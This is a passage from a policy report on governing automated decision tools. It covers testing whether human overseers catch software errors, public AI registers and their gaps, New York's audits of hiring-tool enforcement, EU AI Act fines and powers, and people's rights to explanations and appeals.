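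The proposal has its own weaknesses. A city council may not understand an experiment on human oversight, and a majority may approve a system that harms an unpopular minority. Small agencies could struggle to pay for two rounds of testing. Green also designed the process for governments, and a private insurer has no council to ask for approval. A law could still require the insurer to test its recruiters and give a regulator the results.

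### Testing the overseer

Several European proposals would judge oversight by its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, defines effective oversight in its guidance as human involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" (EDPS, 2025). The legal study *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* recommends continuously assessing whether human control works, because poor control could leave the people affected worse off.

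One way to measure whether human overseers catch errors is to give them a mix of recommendations known to be wrong and known to be correct, then count how many of each they override. The test must include correct recommendations because an overseer who overrides everything will catch every error.

Suppose the software gives a wrong recommendation in 20 of every 1,000 benefit claims. In a test, the caseworker catches 25% of the wrong recommendations and overturns 5% of the correct ones. In 1,000 real claims, she would fix five errors and create 49 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions would rise from 20 to 64. In general, if *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches and *w* the share of correct recommendations she wrongly overturns, her involvement reduces the number of errors only if:

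*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

If the software is wrong in 2% of claims and the caseworker catches 25% of those errors, she will create more errors than she fixes if she overturns more than about 0.5% of the correct recommendations. This illustrates Bainbridge's irony, since the better the software is, the more selective its overseer has to be. If the software were wrong in 200 of 1,000 claims, the same caseworker would fix 50 errors and create 40, a small improvement.

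The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. Someone wrongly refused housing benefit may lose her home, while a wrong approval costs the agency money. An agency might therefore accept several mistaken approvals to prevent one mistaken refusal, but it should make that choice openly and weight the errors accordingly. It should also ensure that no test file leads to a real payment or refusal.

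Discrimination is harder to test for with a single planted file, because each rejection may look reasonable on its own. An agency could instead give different overseers copies of the same application, changing only the name to suggest a different sex or nationality, and check across many files whether they confirm rejections more often for one group. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that such a test should examine the final decisions as well as the software's recommendations, since German participants still preferred Germans when they used an AI that ignored nationality.

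Tests can also overstate how well the caseworker catches errors. If a fifth of the test files contain errors, she will probably be more alert than on an ordinary day, when only one file in 50 does. Managers could also use the results to punish her, which would recreate the moral crumple zone. It would be better for managers to use the results to change how she works, by giving her more time or asking her to record her own view before she sees the recommendation. Some experiments have found that recording a view first improves decisions.

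The studies in this section tested people who received a score or recommendation for one case at a time, not people who supervise AI agents. A test of those supervisors would need errors planted in the middle of the agent's work. In the earlier example of a benefits agent, the agency could put an outdated address in a practice file and record whether the caseworker noticed it before the agent sent the letter, after the claimant failed to reply, or not at all.

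## Public registers, notices and trade secrets

Outsiders have to know that an agency's caseworkers use AI before they can ask whether the agency has tested those caseworkers. They may learn this from a public register, from the agency's notice to an affected person, or from documents requested under a freedom-of-information law. The organisation that uses or sells the system usually writes both the register entry and the notice, and outsiders rarely check either.

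### The EU database

Under Article 71 of the AI Act, the Commission runs a database of high-risk systems, and providers and public bodies enter the information. The table summarises the entries required by *Annex VIII*, based on the European Commission's consolidated text, which includes the Digital Omnibus's changes.

| Who | What they must enter | What readers will not find |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Product name, purpose, a short description of the data and how the system works, countries of sale, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Test results and technical documentation |
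| Public body that uses one | Its name, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments | The full assessments |
| Provider that claims an exemption | Product name, purpose, the condition it relies on, whether the system is still on sale | Its reasons and the countries of sale |
| Private company that uses a system | Nothing | That it uses the system |

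Private deployers may register voluntarily, according to the act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, but they have little reason to. A journalist will be able to search the database for hiring tools sold in Ireland, but not for the Irish employers that use them.

The act does not require an official to verify an entry before it appears in the database. Public bodies help enforce registration, because they must not use a high-risk system that they find missing from the database and must tell the provider or distributor about the omission. This gives providers that sell to governments a commercial reason to register, which those that sell only to private employers lack.

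Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read the closed section of the EU database, which covers policing, migration, asylum and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, its entries are shorter and leave out how the system works and both impact assessment summaries. If the provider of a police tool has claimed an exemption, the entry also omits which condition the provider relied on.

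There is good reason to hide some of this information from the public, because a smuggler might use a list of border-control tools to choose a route. That reason does not seem to explain why the authorities' copy should contain less information than the public one.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission had proposed to remove exempted systems from the database altogether. Digital rights campaigners argued in EDRi's *AI Omnibus* that this would risk turning the act into self-regulation, because a provider could leave the register simply by deciding its product was not high-risk.

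Legislators kept the registration but removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries from the form. The European Union still calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and says the shorter form will reduce costs. The saving is probably small, because the provider must still write down its full reasoning before sale and could have pasted a summary into the form. The public will see that a company considers its product a narrow procedural tool, but only an authority can require the company to explain why.

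The start date of the registration duty is also unclear. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty is in the fifth section, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. However, the postponed sections include the rules that define high-risk systems, so providers probably do not have to register anything until December 2027.

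### Four working registers

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2021) is a template for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools. They fill it in themselves and email it to a central team, which publishes it. The standard is now mandatory for central government, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

The government then promised to publish, by the end of that year, a record of every tool that the standard covered and its departments had identified by March. It kept the promise, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a favourable account on the OECD's AI website, and the total number of records had reached 125 by April 2026. But the target did not include tools that departments had overlooked or tools in the public bodies attached to departments.

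The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022 and left publication largely voluntary. The register held several hundred entries by late 2024. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had named 433 AI systems in its survey. Only about 5% were in the register. Many were experiments or internal tools that the public may not need to know about, but the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems.

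US federal agencies compile annual inventories of their AI uses, which the Office of Management and Budget collects. Together, the 2024 inventories list more than 2,000 uses. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies it examined.

Local Law 35 requires New York City agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. A tool counts if it uses machine learning or similar analysis, helps make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 in 2024 and 31 in 2022. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported no tools.

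Some of the entries are informative. The city's child protection agency says it investigates about 50,000 cases a year and has the staff to give 3,000 of them an extra quality review. A model selects the cases in which it predicts the greatest risk of severe harm. The agency describes the training data, including the number of records, and states that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores. It does not give an error rate, so readers cannot tell how many children in danger the model misses.

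The agencies also decide for themselves which tools to list. At a hearing transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024), council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked how the technology office knew that the lists were complete. Alex Foard, an official there, replied that the office advises agencies and asks them to certify that they have complied with the law, and "we accept that certification".

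| Register | Who writes the entries | Role of the central office | Entries | What is known about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Departments and other central bodies | Publishes the records | 125 (April 2026) | Departments have published the tools they had identified by March 2025 |
| Netherlands | Public bodies, largely by choice | Runs the website | Several hundred (late 2024) | About 5% of 433 AI systems were listed |
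| US federal government | Agencies | Collects the inventories | More than 2,000 (2024) | 15 of 20 inventories had missing or wrong data in 2023 |
| New York City | Agencies | Advises agencies and compiles the list | 86 (2025) | The office does not verify that lists are complete |

The counts are not comparable because each government defines its tools differently, and a high count does not mean a register is complete. The Dutch figure is the most useful in the table because the auditors checked the register against a second list they had drawn up.

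Other governments could do the same. Suppose auditors searched New York's contracts and budgets and found 20 tools that belonged on the city's list, 12 of which were on it. They would estimate that the list was 60% complete and that the city had about 143 such tools, not just the 86 listed. The real total would probably be higher, because the tools auditors find easily are also the ones agencies remember to report.

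### The Comptroller's audits in New York

New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, has audited government use of AI three times since 2023. The first audit covered four city agencies from 2019 to 2022. Only the child protection agency kept detailed records of its AI tools, according to City & State's *State comptroller*. The education department had not reported software that writes personalised lesson plans. In 2020 agencies had told the city about 23 tools, but the city published only 16. Tools in a pilot phase could go undisclosed.

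The police department cited a federal laboratory's evaluation of its facial recognition tool, but the auditors found no evidence that the department had reviewed the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool needed to be.

The second audit, in April 2025, covered the state's own agencies. The state's technology office had no inventory of AI systems more than a year after it issued an AI policy, according to NYPPL's *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025), a post on a blog about public employment law. The office learned of a system when an agency wanted to buy one or asked for help. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight because it did not consider the software AI, although the state's definition includes it.

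That example shows how an inventory can fail even when every official answers honestly, since the department could have reported all the AI it believed it had and still left out the system most people would want to know about. In December 2025 the state enacted a law requiring agencies to disclose their automated decision-making tools, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S07599* (2025). The law's effect will depend partly on who decides what counts as such a tool.

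On 27 August 2026, DiNapoli's office published a follow-up on the city. The city had only partly implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations, Smart Cities Dive reported, and its process for assessing AI risks was still in development in April. It had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). The city relied heavily on agencies to report their own tools and, in some cases, to volunteer for risk assessments.

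The technology office responded, correctly, that its latest list contained a record number of tools. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, since the office had recently asked 24 more offices to take part. But agencies may also have bought more AI, in which case the list could grow every year without becoming more complete.

### Notices to individuals

People can learn from notices about the private uses that registers leave out. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. The insurer will have to tell applicants about the scoring software, even though it does not have to register as a user.

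The insurer writes the notice and does not have to send a copy to any authority. If the insurer sends no notice, the applicant is unlikely to complain, because she does not know there was anything to disclose. The students who looked for notices under New York City's hiring law likewise could not tell whether an employer without one had anything to disclose.

Each notice also informs only one person. An applicant learns that software scored her, but a union or journalist who wants to know which insurers use that software would have to find applicants to every insurer and compare their notices. Lawmakers could solve this at little expense by requiring deployers to file the standard text of each notice with a regulator that publishes it.

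### Requests for documents

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask for records that a government has not published. These laws generally do not apply to private companies, so an applicant rejected by an insurer could not use them to get the insurer's records. Even public bodies can withhold trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or an investigation.

The federal exemption is broader than New York State's. New York protects confidential business records, other than trade secrets, only if their release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, federal law can protect information if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A software vendor can meet that test for almost anything it has not made public.

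One request for police records in New York took about two years. In June 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, asked the city's police for records on predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crimes will occur. The department refused, and the centre sued in December 2016 after an internal appeal failed. The police argued that the records contained vendors' confidential information and could help criminals.

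In December 2017 a state judge ordered the department to hand over much of the material, including summaries of its trials with vendors and some of the software's past predictions. The documents arrived in 2018 and showed that the police had tried products from three companies before building their own system.

The centre largely won, so disclosure was possible despite the exemptions. But it had lawyers, knew what to ask for and could wait, while a benefit claimant who needs the records for an appeal usually has only weeks to get them.

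### Records the government never had

A request can also fail because the agency never obtained the information. DiNapoli's auditors found that New York's prison service uses AI to monitor prisoners' phone calls but does not measure the system's error rate, so no request could produce it. The vendor told the auditors how it tries to reduce bias, but its contract does not require it to reduce bias.

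The state's Office for the Aging gives older people a talking device meant to relieve loneliness. Its officials told the auditors that the vendor was responsible for the accuracy of the device's answers, although this was not in the contract. The officials did not know whether the vendor could use the recorded data to build other products.

An agency can best keep a vendor from withholding information as a trade secret by negotiating disclosure before it signs the contract. It can make error rates, test reports and permission to publish them a condition of the sale, and a vendor that refuses risks losing the business to a competitor. Once the agency depends on the product, it has much less leverage. Small agencies may have little leverage even at the start, particularly if only one company sells what they need.

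### Fraud detection and the case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure can help people commit fraud. Dishonest claimants who know what triggers a check can avoid it, and the agency then loses money that it owes to honest claimants.

Suppose an agency checks every claim of $1,000 or more and a random 5% of smaller ones. Someone who knows this can file a false claim for $990 and get away with it 95% of the time. The fraud loses money on average only if the penalty for getting caught is above about $18,800 (0.95 × $990 / 0.05). Random checks would be a weak defence unless the agency made many more of them, so it has good reason to keep the $1,000 threshold secret.

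Disclosing how a fraud-detection model works helps cheats only if they can change their behaviour in response. Until 2021, Rotterdam used a model to choose which benefit recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained the model and found that it used 315 pieces of information, including age, sex and command of Dutch. Publishing that list would have given fraudsters little help, since claimants cannot change their age to avoid a check, and it would have let other people object to the inputs while the city was still using the model.

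Error rates are even safer to publish. If a model wrongly flags 12% of disabled claimants and 6% of everyone else, a fraudster gains almost nothing from knowing it, but a disability charity learns that it has reason to complain. The risk also fades with time, because fraudsters can learn little about current checks from old predictions and abandoned rules.

Vendors also have a partial case for secrecy. A competitor could copy published code, so a company that spent years on a product can fairly object to releasing its code. That objection does not extend to the product's name, purpose and accuracy, which the EU database will show for hiring tools.

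Security exemptions can be narrow too. New York City's Local Law 35 forbids disclosures that would endanger safety or interfere with investigations, according to AGORA's summary, *New York City Council No. 1806-A*. The city's public list still includes three police department tools. The EU could likewise have removed sensitive details from police entries instead of closing the whole section.

### Who reads the entries

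A register might improve an agency's conduct even if hardly anyone reads it, because officials who have to describe a tool in public may discover that they cannot explain it. There is little direct evidence of this. Australian federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025. Many of these statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), so the agencies apparently did not expect many readers.

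In the summer of 2025, New York City's technology office held four meetings in Queens libraries, with 10 to 30 people at each. It then revised its list of agencies' tools, asking for more detail on data and vendors and adding questions about how independently each tool works and how often staff use it. The meetings improved the list even though few people came, but getting an agency to change a tool is harder.

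At the 2024 hearing, Gutiérrez noted that the Department of Buildings had reported no tools for the city's list. Yet the state's first audit had found that the department allows private inspectors to use AI when they examine building façades, and that it kept no record of which tools they used. Gutiérrez asked the technology office to raise this with the department, and Foard agreed, but the department again reported no tools for 2025. It may be complying with the law, since it says that it does not use AI itself and is not responsible for the inspectors' tools. But the public still does not know which AI tools inspectors use to help decide whether a façade is safe.

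On 25 November 2025 a city council committee held a hearing on a bill to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, according to tldrgov's *Committee on Technology* (2025), and the council passed the legislation before the end of the year. The office is to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for public complaints. It was due by June 2026. City Hall said in August that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts, but by early September it had announced nothing more, according to Route Fifty. If all six posts were filled, each staff member would have about 14 of the listed tools to examine, plus any that the agencies had left out.

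## How regulators detect and punish violations

A register or a notice changes little unless somebody with legal power acts on what it reveals. Suppose the insurer is in New York City and has never commissioned a bias audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) first needs a signal, such as a complaint, that the insurer uses a scoring tool. It must then open an investigation, get records that show how the recruiter uses the scores, and find that the law covers the tool and that the insurer has no audit. Only then can it seek a fine before a city tribunal and make the insurer get an audit or stop using the tool.

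New York is one of the few places where outsiders have tested most of these steps. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025.

### Two complaints in two years

The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in the whole period, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. To find out why it received so few, the auditors phoned 311, the city's information line, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. Three of their 12 calls reached the department. Operators sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer.

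The 75% failure rate that DLA Piper and others quote is based on twelve test calls, too few for a precise figure. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. The city also did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article by Timko and Schmidt for a consultancy that advises employers.

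A better phone line would not help much. Two complaints arrived, so if three-quarters of real complaints were also lost, probably only about eight people tried to complain in a city of more than eight million.

DCWP's complaint page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lets people report an employer that used a tool without the required audit or notice. The larger problem is that applicants normally learn about the tool from the notice, so an employer that breaks the law by not sending one also makes a complaint less likely. An employer that sends notices but renews its audit a month late is much easier to report than one that ignores the law completely.

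Job applicants who get a rejection or hear nothing don't know why. "Job-seekers are none the wiser", the journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service in *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. The department also had trouble identifying violations, particularly when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to DiNapoli's newsletter, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx reposted as *Office of the New York State Comptroller* (2025).

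A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply. Four days before the audit period ended, the department's then commissioner told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that the department had not checked whether its intake system was capturing complaints under the law.

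### One problem or seventeen

The department reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

The auditors found 17 potential violations among the 32 companies, but several may belong to one company, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. The sample also leaves out the worst cases, because neither review covered an employer that used a tool and published nothing. The department took the names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits, so every company in the sample had at least tried to comply.

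The department had written an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it. It also did not consult the city's technology office, though the two had an arrangement for technical help. Mayuga testified that the department lacked expertise in artificial intelligence and discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this.

The last step, enforcement, also failed. Timko and Schmidt report that enforcement actions were rare and that the department did not check whether employers had fixed the problems.

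### The department's reply and a new commissioner

The department agreed to carry out 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, a system for tracking complaints, more use of the technology office, and interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. It also said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because it was short of resources.

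But the agency declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and it would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors found. The first two changes would do the most to address the circularity. The agency's claim that there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance is also weak, because it has hardly looked for any.

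The argument about resources is stronger. An investigator looking for unaudited hiring tools isn't recovering unpaid wages, and workers who are owed wages are easier to find and compensate. Still, some leads take little work to find. The Comptroller's auditors searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission for the names of companies that sell or use these tools, and the department could do the same without leaving the office.

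Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026. According to WilmerHale, the city has since expanded the department's staff and added a research and analytics division, and the commissioner can subpoena documents. In February, DCWP (2026) announced citywide inspections and sent compliance notices to more than 270 employment agencies. The new division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

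The department can detect violations without waiting for complaints, at least where it knows whom to inspect, as it does with employment agencies, which must register with the city. Employers that score applicants with software do not have to register, so the department would have to build its own list before it could send them notices.

*As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (The Chief, October 2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These could well include Local Law 144, but neither the inspections nor the DoorDash case concerned it, and no fine under the law seems to have become public so far. Posts such as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* predict a crackdown, but law firms and compliance vendors have a commercial reason to expect one.

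### What ignoring the law costs

A simple model of deterrence multiplies the fine by the chance of having to pay it. If the result is lower than the cost of compliance, an employer that cares only about money will ignore the law.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. The table uses a $500 fine for the first day and a 1% chance per year that an employer without an audit is caught and fined. The 1% is an assumption for illustration, not an estimate.

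| Days of unlawful use the department proves | Total fine | Expected fine at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $5 |
| 30 | $15,000 to $44,000 | $150 to $440 |
| 365 | $182,500 to $546,500 | $1,825 to $5,465 |

An audit of a single tool costs about $1,500 to $2,000, while large firms charge five figures for complex work, according to *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?* by Langley (2026), who sells these audits. At $2,000, the audit costs about as much as the lowest expected fine for a full year and much less than the highest. But an employer that expects the department to prove only a month of use saves at least $1,560 by skipping the audit.

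The fines are therefore not obviously too low. If the department proved a full year of use and charged the maximum, a roughly 0.4% chance of being caught would be enough to make a $2,000 audit worth buying. The actual chance may be lower. If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the department found, its reviewers caught about 6% of them. Suppose they also review one in 20 non-compliant employers each year, which is again an assumption and probably a generous one. The chance of detection is then 5% × 6%, or 0.3%, and the expected cost of even the maximum fine for a full year is only about $1,600, less than the price of the audit.

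If the reviewers had caught every violation in the files they opened, the same number of reviews would have raised the expected fine to about $27,000. Making the fines 17 times higher would in theory have the same effect at no cost to the city, but almost nobody would pay them, and the department and the public still wouldn't learn which tools employers are using.

The model leaves out the bad publicity an employer may fear, which makes compliance more attractive, and the risk that a poor audit result leads to a discrimination case, which makes it less attractive. It also leaves out fines for missing notices. Each applicant who gets no notice is a separate violation, so if all of the insurer's 400 applicants lived in the city, these fines alone could total about $200,000 at $500 each.

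### Europe's market surveillance authorities

The EU's AI Act lets regulators impose higher fines and gives them stronger powers than New York's law does, but regulators have barely begun to use them. Each member state must designate at least one market surveillance authority to supervise companies and one notifying authority to supervise the notified bodies. Financial supervisors will normally oversee the AI that banks use for credit scoring. Data protection authorities or similar bodies will oversee the biometric systems that police use.

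Only three of the 27 EU member states had designated both kinds of authority by early 2025, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). By early 2026 all 27 had designated authorities, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, and that January Finland became the first country with a fully operational enforcement system.

A designated authority may still have few staff. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* says that enforcement capacity "does not yet exist in most jurisdictions", and in July 2026 the EU cited slow progress in setting up authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Nobody seems to have published how many authorities have enough staff, but the number is probably well below 27. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says Brussels and the member states are recruiting from the same small pool of specialists, so when one authority hires an expert,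 another may be left with a vacancy.

As of early 2026, no authority had announced an enforcement action under the EU's AI Act, although fines for prohibited practices had been possible since August 2025. This is little evidence of how regulators will police hiring or credit tools, because the duties for those tools do not start until December 2027. Member states have about a year left to hire inspectors for these tools.

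Under Article 74, an authority can demand a provider's full documentation and the data it used to train and test a high-risk system. It can also get the source code, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Leaving the code until last makes sense for the insurer's scoring software, because an inspector would learn more about whether the tool marks women down by running 1,000 applications through it than by reading its code.

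If the system breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. New York's department has no such power over a tool with a low impact ratio.

### Incident reports and equality bodies

The AI Act gives authorities several ways to learn of possible violations besides their own inspections. Under Article 85, anyone who believes that a company has violated the act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account but does not have to investigate each one. People still have to know or suspect that an AI system was involved before they can complain, so the EU partly shares New York's problem. Complaints should work somewhat better where deployers obey their duty to tell people about the system.

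Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as anti-discrimination law. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days if someone has died and within 2 days if the breach is widespread or the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority.

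Requiring providers to report incidents will probably work best for physical accidents, such as an infusion pump giving a patient an overdose, which a nurse would notice. If hiring software ranks qualified women too low, each woman gets an ordinary rejection, and nobody sees an incident until someone compares the results for men and women. The provider would then have to conclude that its product had probably caused unlawful discrimination, and report it to the authority that can fine it.

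Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights may fill part of this gap. Article 77 gives them access to documents that companies must keep under the act, when their work requires it. If the documents do not show whether a system discriminated, these authorities can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

An equality body could follow up a vague suspicion of discrimination by asking for a system's test results. For example, it might receive complaints from 15 women whom the same insurer had rejected, none of whom knew that the insurer used scoring software. However, the equality body cannot impose fines under the AI Act, and most of the documents it would want will not exist until providers are required to write them.

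### The scale of the fines

Violations of most duties on high-risk systems carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. An insurer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for violating a high-risk duty, and a software company with a turnover of €5 million up to €150,000.

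These are maximums, and the authority must consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and how many people it affected. At the insurer's maximum, a 0.3% chance of detection would mean an expected fine of €180,000, more than four times the highest compliance estimate of €40,400 per system. For the small software company, the expected fine would be €450. A company that sells hiring tools to hundreds of employers may therefore have less to fear from fines than any one of its larger customers, although an order to withdraw its only product could put it out of business.

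The act also does not set a fine for every duty. In the version adopted in 2024, the €15 million ceiling covers the deployer's duty to assign competent overseers but not its duty to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. Any fine for skipping that assessment depends on national law. Each member state also decides whether and how much its public bodies can be fined, so a welfare agency may be fined less than a bank for the same violation.

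### Colorado's sixty days to fix a violation

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's AI act, which starts to apply to companies in January 2027. This gives companies a single interpretation of the law and spares them many private lawsuits over paperwork. It also makes enforcement depend on one office's budget and priorities.

That office should learn of possible violations more easily than New York's does, because employers must send rejected applicants a letter from which they can learn what to complain about. If an employer doesn't send the letter, the applicant is in the same position as one in New York.

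The sixty days that a company gets to fix a violation weaken deterrence. An employer that has sent no letters can wait for the attorney general to notice, send them within the sixty days and pay no fine. For any violation that a company can fully repair, the expected fine is close to zero, however good the state is at detection. Defenders can argue that the state wants letters more than fines, and that a small business may have made an honest mistake. That is a fair reason for leniency toward a company that tried to comply, but the rule gives the same sixty days to one that did not.

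### An Italian case from inspection to repeat offence

Data protection authorities have more experience with automated decisions than any AI regulator, because the GDPR has applied since 2018. One of the clearest cases concerns Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the food delivery company Glovo. Its software gave each rider an "excellence" score, based partly on feedback from customers and restaurants, and riders with high scores could book the best shifts first.

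Italy's data protection authority examined Foodinho during a series of inspections of delivery companies, so detection did not depend on a rider realizing that an algorithm had cost him shifts. It worked with the Spanish authority because Foodinho's parent company, Glovo, has its headquarters in Spain. In 2021 it found that Foodinho had not properly told riders how the system worked, had not ensured that its results were accurate, and had given riders no way to contest a decision or have a person intervene. It fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to correct these failings and check its algorithms for errors and discrimination.

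Every step of the chain worked up to that point, but the correction was less successful. Foodinho challenged the fine, and the litigation reached Italy's highest court in 2023. Meanwhile, a rider died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence in 2022, and the platform sent his account an automated message that it had deactivated him for breaking its terms. The authority opened a second investigation. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders, and it again found that riders could not contest the scoring system's decisions or get a human to intervene.

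The second fine, for the repeat offence, was almost twice as high as the first. But it came more than three years after the first order, and inspectors returned only after a death that made national news. A regulator that orders a company to change an algorithm could set a date for retesting it, as a fire inspector does after finding a blocked exit.

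## Explanations, appeals and lawsuits by affected people

Fines go to the state, so even a successful investigation may do nothing for the people a system harmed. If an authority fined the insurer €1 million over its scoring tool, the woman in 212th place would get neither money nor an interview. She normally has to act herself, and at each step she needs information that the insurer holds. The table shows the steps she could take in the EU, assuming that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply.

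| Step | What she can use | What she must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that software scored her | A notice from the insurer (AI Act, Article 26) or an access request (GDPR, Article 15) | Nothing if the notice arrives; otherwise enough to ask |
| Get an explanation | GDPR, Article 15, or AI Act, Article 86 | That software played a part in the decision |
| Correct her data | GDPR, Article 16 | Which fact is wrong |
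| Appeal | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Why the software ranked her low |
| Complain | A data protection authority, or a market surveillance authority (AI Act, Article 85) | Which rule the insurer may have broken |
| Sue and prove harm | Discrimination law, or compensation under the GDPR | How other applicants fared, and what the ranking cost her |

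A job applicant can have a factual error corrected, such as a two-year job that the software recorded as a gap in employment, though someone else may have the post by then. A score of 41 is harder to correct because it is a prediction, and the software may have calculated it properly from accurate data.

Some people don't know there is a record to correct. HR Dive (2026) describes a California lawsuit that accuses the software company Eightfold AI of compiling reports on job applicants without their knowledge. The plaintiffs say the company drew on unverified outside sources to rank candidates by their "likelihood of success".

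Deadlines also make it harder to sue. Before suing under the main US employment discrimination laws, a rejected applicant must normally file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 180 days, or 300 in many states. The period usually starts with the rejection, so someone who learns a year later that software was used may be too late.

### Two rights to an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Article 86* from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes it harmed her health, safety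 or fundamental rights. It covers the uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The woman in 212th place would therefore probably rely on the GDPR, since nobody read her application. An applicant in 40th place, whose file the recruiter opened and rejected partly because of the score, would rely on Article 86. According to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the Article 86 right is likely to have limited practical effect, given the GDPR's existing right. Its effect may be greater than that, because employers often keep a person in the process and can then argue that the GDPR's right doesn't apply.

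Article 86 sets no deadline for an answer, whereas the GDPR normally allows one month. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the list of duties that carry the €15 million fine, and Article 86 is not on it. An insurer therefore risks that fine if it never tells applicants about its software, but risks only whatever national law provides if it tells them and then refuses to explain a decision. People may also have no right to an explanation if a deployer uses an unchanged tool from before December 2027, because of the exemption for older systems that SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) summarises.

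The start date of Article 86 is unclear, like that of the registration duty. Most of the act, apparently including this article, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But because legislators postponed the definition of a high-risk system, a deployer can argue that it owes no explanation until December 2027.

### Complaints to an authority

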